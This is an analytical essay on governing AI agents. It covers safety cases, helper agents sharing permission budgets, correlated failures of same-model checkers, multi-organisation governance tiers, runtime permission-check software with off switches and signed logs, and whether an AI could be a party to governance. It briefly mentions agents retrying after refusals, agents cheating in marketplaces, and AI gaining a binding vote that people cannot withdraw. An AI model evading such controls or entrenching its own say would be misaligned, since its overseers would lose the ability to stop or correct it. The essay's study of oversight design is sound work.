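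On 28 September, with the pause still in force, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because AI models gain new and complex abilities that make it hard to argue for their safety as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI also required reviews before a model moved from research to use by staff and before its release. The requirement to produce safety documents adds governance to the management work of writing them, but it will restrain the company only if a reviewer can refuse approval and enforce the refusal.

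### Agents that direct other agents

An agent that hands work to helpers chooses their goals. Suppose the retailer gives a lead agent 1,000 claims to settle, and the lead agent creates 20 helpers and gives each a share of the claims as its goal. This is management, because the lead agent is organising resources under the retailer's authority to reach a goal the retailer set. Both the retailer and the lead agent can stop a helper, but only the retailer can be sure of stopping the lead agent.

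In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) found that multi-agent systems were used mainly in programming, where an agent may create helpers to work on parts of a task in parallel. The organisations they consulted had not yet deliberately connected agents across different business functions.

Reid and colleagues advise that new agents should generally receive only a subset of their creator's permissions. This is sensible, but giving several agents the same numerical limit multiplies the total. If the lead agent may pay out $2,000 a day and gives each of 20 helpers the same limit, no helper has more authority than the lead agent, but together they can pay out $40,000 a day. The helpers should instead share one daily budget of $2,000.

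Another old rule of management is that nobody should both make a payment and approve it. A lead agent can appear to follow this rule by creating a second agent to check the one that makes payments. Suppose the paying agent gets 2% of its decisions wrong. An independent checker that misses one mistake in ten would leave errors in 0.2% of decisions. If the checker runs on the same model and tends to overlook the same things, it might miss nine mistakes in ten, leaving errors in 1.8%. Reid and colleagues warn that many copies of one agent can all fail in the same way, which is much less likely with employees who think independently.

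Chin and colleagues recommend that organisations give an AI more responsibility in small, reversible steps, and take some of it back when the AI does worse than whatever it replaced. They would let AI help to set low-level goals, because people can check the results soon afterwards. For high-level goals they would use it only as an adviser, since the effects of a bad strategy may take years to appear. A lead agent could choose which helper gets which claim, but it could not decide what makes a claim valid.

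A person or company still has to answer for the result, however the agents divide the work. Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party to answer for each agent's actions, the business process it carries out and the limits on it. A helper agent may exist for only four minutes, so the retailer's records must show which agent created it and who authorised that agent. Even then, an error may arise from the way several agents interacted rather than from a single faulty decision. The retailer can still take responsibility for all the agents, because it chose to run them.

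### Agents from different organisations

No single company can take responsibility in this way when agents belong to several owners. Reid and colleagues sort such systems into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

| Tier | Example | Who sets the common rules | Who can intervene | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | The retailer's 20 refund agents | The retailer | The retailer, for every agent | The retailer |
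| Federated governance | Firms' agents trade returned lamps on a shared marketplace | The firms together, or the marketplace | Each firm for its own agents, while the marketplace can exclude one | Each firm, under the marketplace's rules |
| Open environments | An unknown agent sends the retailer a claim | Nobody, apart from voluntary standards | Each agent's owner, if it has one who is paying attention | Perhaps nobody whom the retailer can find |

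Singh would class most of what happens in the singular tier as management, because one party can command all the others. The tiers are still useful for seeing how far a company's own controls reach. In the federated tier, a retailer can switch off its own agent but not its partner's. In an open environment, the retailer can't assume that the other agent's owner has agreed to any rules, so Reid and colleagues advise it to distrust the agent by default and verify each interaction.

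Trouble can arise between agents even when each does what its owner wants. Chin and colleagues mention two booksellers on Amazon whose automatic pricing programs reacted to each other until one book cost more than $23 million. In a simplified version, one program always charges 1% less than its rival, and the other charges 25% more. Each round of changes multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, so a $40 book passes $1 million after 48 rounds. Neither program alone produces this positive feedback. Either seller could prevent it by setting a maximum price, but a marketplace rule requiring one would have the advantage of covering every seller.

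Reid and colleagues say that an organisation enters a higher tier by deciding to deploy agents there. This is less clear for a shop with a public claims page because, as they also note, customers' own agents have begun to use services that companies built for people. A retailer may therefore be dealing with unknown agents without having decided to, and its staff may still think that a person is writing each message. It can respond by limiting what any claimant, human or not, can obtain, but it can't create a reliable system of identities for agents by itself, because that would take shared standards and someone to pay for them.

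### "Runtime governance" software

Some companies sell software that checks what an agent is about to do, and call this governance. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) describe such a product from their company, Aurite AI, in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*. It has five parts, which they call discovery, identity, governance, attestation and supply chain. Before each action takes effect, the governance part checks whether the agent is allowed to take it.

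Suppose the refund agent tries to send a customer a $50 gift card:

1. The agent asks the software for permission, and the software confirms which agent is asking.
2. It looks for a rule that permits the action. Nobody has written one for gift cards, so it refuses.
3. It records that the agent attempted an unknown type of action. Repeated attempts go into the same entry, because an agent that meets a refusal may try again thousands of times and fill up the log.
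4. An employee sees the entry and decides whether to write a rule about gift cards.

Software that checks each request before allowing it works well for agents that choose their own steps, because nobody has to predict every action in advance. The software also checks an off switch at each request, so pressing the switch stops the agent's next action, though it can't recall a payment that the software has already allowed.

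In this design, every action has to wait for an answer, and if the software breaks down, it refuses everything. If it is down 0.1% of the time, an agent that makes 10,000 decisions a week will have about ten refused for that reason alone. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge these drawbacks and say they have no measured results from customers. They had four of the five parts running in private trials and had not yet connected the check on an agent's components to the rest.

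"Runtime control" or "permission enforcement" would describe the permission check better than "governance", because the check enforces limits that somebody else sets. It doesn't set purposes, choose who may write the rules or hold anybody answerable. At the retailer, the employee who decides about gift cards sets the limit, the software and anyone with access to the switch can intervene, and the retailer answers to the customer. There is still a case for "governance", since the check enforces limits and "governor" was the name of an automatic device on steam engines long before anyone applied "governance" to software.

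The word "governance" fits the attestation part better. This part keeps a signed record of every decision, which a customer can export and check without relying on the vendor. The record helps people hold one another accountable. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that an insider with access to both the database and the signing system could rewrite it, but anyone who had kept an earlier copy could then show that it had changed.

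A misleading name can do harm if a board buys a product labelled "governance" and assumes that the purchase has settled who may change the rules. OpenAI's labels are clearer. Its newsroom page, *Safety*, lists a tool called Control Room for tracking and stopping AI workloads, while its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers matters such as the company's duties under the EU AI Act.

### Could an AI be a party to governance?

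In all these cases, people set the limits on agents. Whether an AI could ever help set limits in its own right depends partly on what qualifies something as a participant in governance.

Chin and colleagues count anything that can set goals as an entity, whether biological, social or partly a machine. They would include an AI whose behaviour was sufficiently goal-directed, conscious or not, and they point out that people already speak of what corporations want. The comparison is fair, since corporations make contracts, join standards bodies and appear in court. A party to governance therefore need not be human. Singh defines governance as something that autonomous entities do, and these might also include a sufficiently autonomous AI.

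Agents may also become useful in making rules. Two firms' agents could agree on delivery terms faster than their managers could read them, and an AI might foresee a loophole that a committee had missed. Albania has appointed an AI chatbot, Diella, as a minister, and Chin and colleagues say that in this case AI has taken over decisions "at least on paper". But helping to make rules doesn't make an agent a party to them, just as a lawyer can negotiate every line of a contract without being bound by it, because the contract belongs to the client.

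The main argument against giving AI agents a role in governance is that they can't be held accountable for what they do. ISO/IEC 38507 holds that governance is for humans, who can face penalties or removal from office. Reid and colleagues likewise find that dismissal and liability don't deter agents, because their identities are temporary. If a retailer's agent breaks an agreement, the retailer can delete it and start an identical copy a minute later. Corporations can be held accountable even though they aren't human, because their owners can lose money and their directors can lose their jobs.

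One could try to give an agent something to lose. A marketplace could, for example, require every agent to leave a $1,000 deposit, which it forfeits if caught cheating. If cheating gains $50 and the marketplace catches one cheat in ten, the expected loss is $100, so an agent that pursues profit will do better by being honest. This might work well as control. But the retailer provided the deposit and bears the loss, while the agent adjusts to the penalty much as a thermostat adjusts to the cold. Jonas's question about the robot looking for its charger applies here too, since the loss may not matter to the agent at all. This objection would be much weaker if a future AI owned its deposit and had interests of its own.

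Copying would remain a problem even then. If the marketplace gave each agent one vote on its rules, a retailer with 20 agents would outvote a repair company with one, and could start 1,000 more before the next ballot. If it gave each firm one vote, the agents would only represent their firms. Giving each person one vote works partly because people can't copy themselves. An AI would need a single, lasting identity before others could safely treat it as a member, and somebody would have to enforce that.

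People who expect AI systems to have interests can argue that it would be wrong to govern them forever without giving them a say. Those in power have often wrongly judged others unfit to take part. But if giving AI systems a say proves to be a mistake, it may be permanent. Chin and colleagues discuss people who would welcome AI as humanity's successor, and warn that humanity might give up its ability to set goals. A society can stop asking an AI for advice on its rules, but it may need the AI's agreement to take away a binding vote.

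Present AI agents aren't parties, because they act on behalf of someone else who has to answer for them. A German court applied this principle in a case about the AI summaries in Google's search results. Chin and colleagues report that the court held that the company that designs and runs an AI system is liable for the damage when the AI makes new statements that don't appear in its sources. None of this proves that an AI could never be a party.
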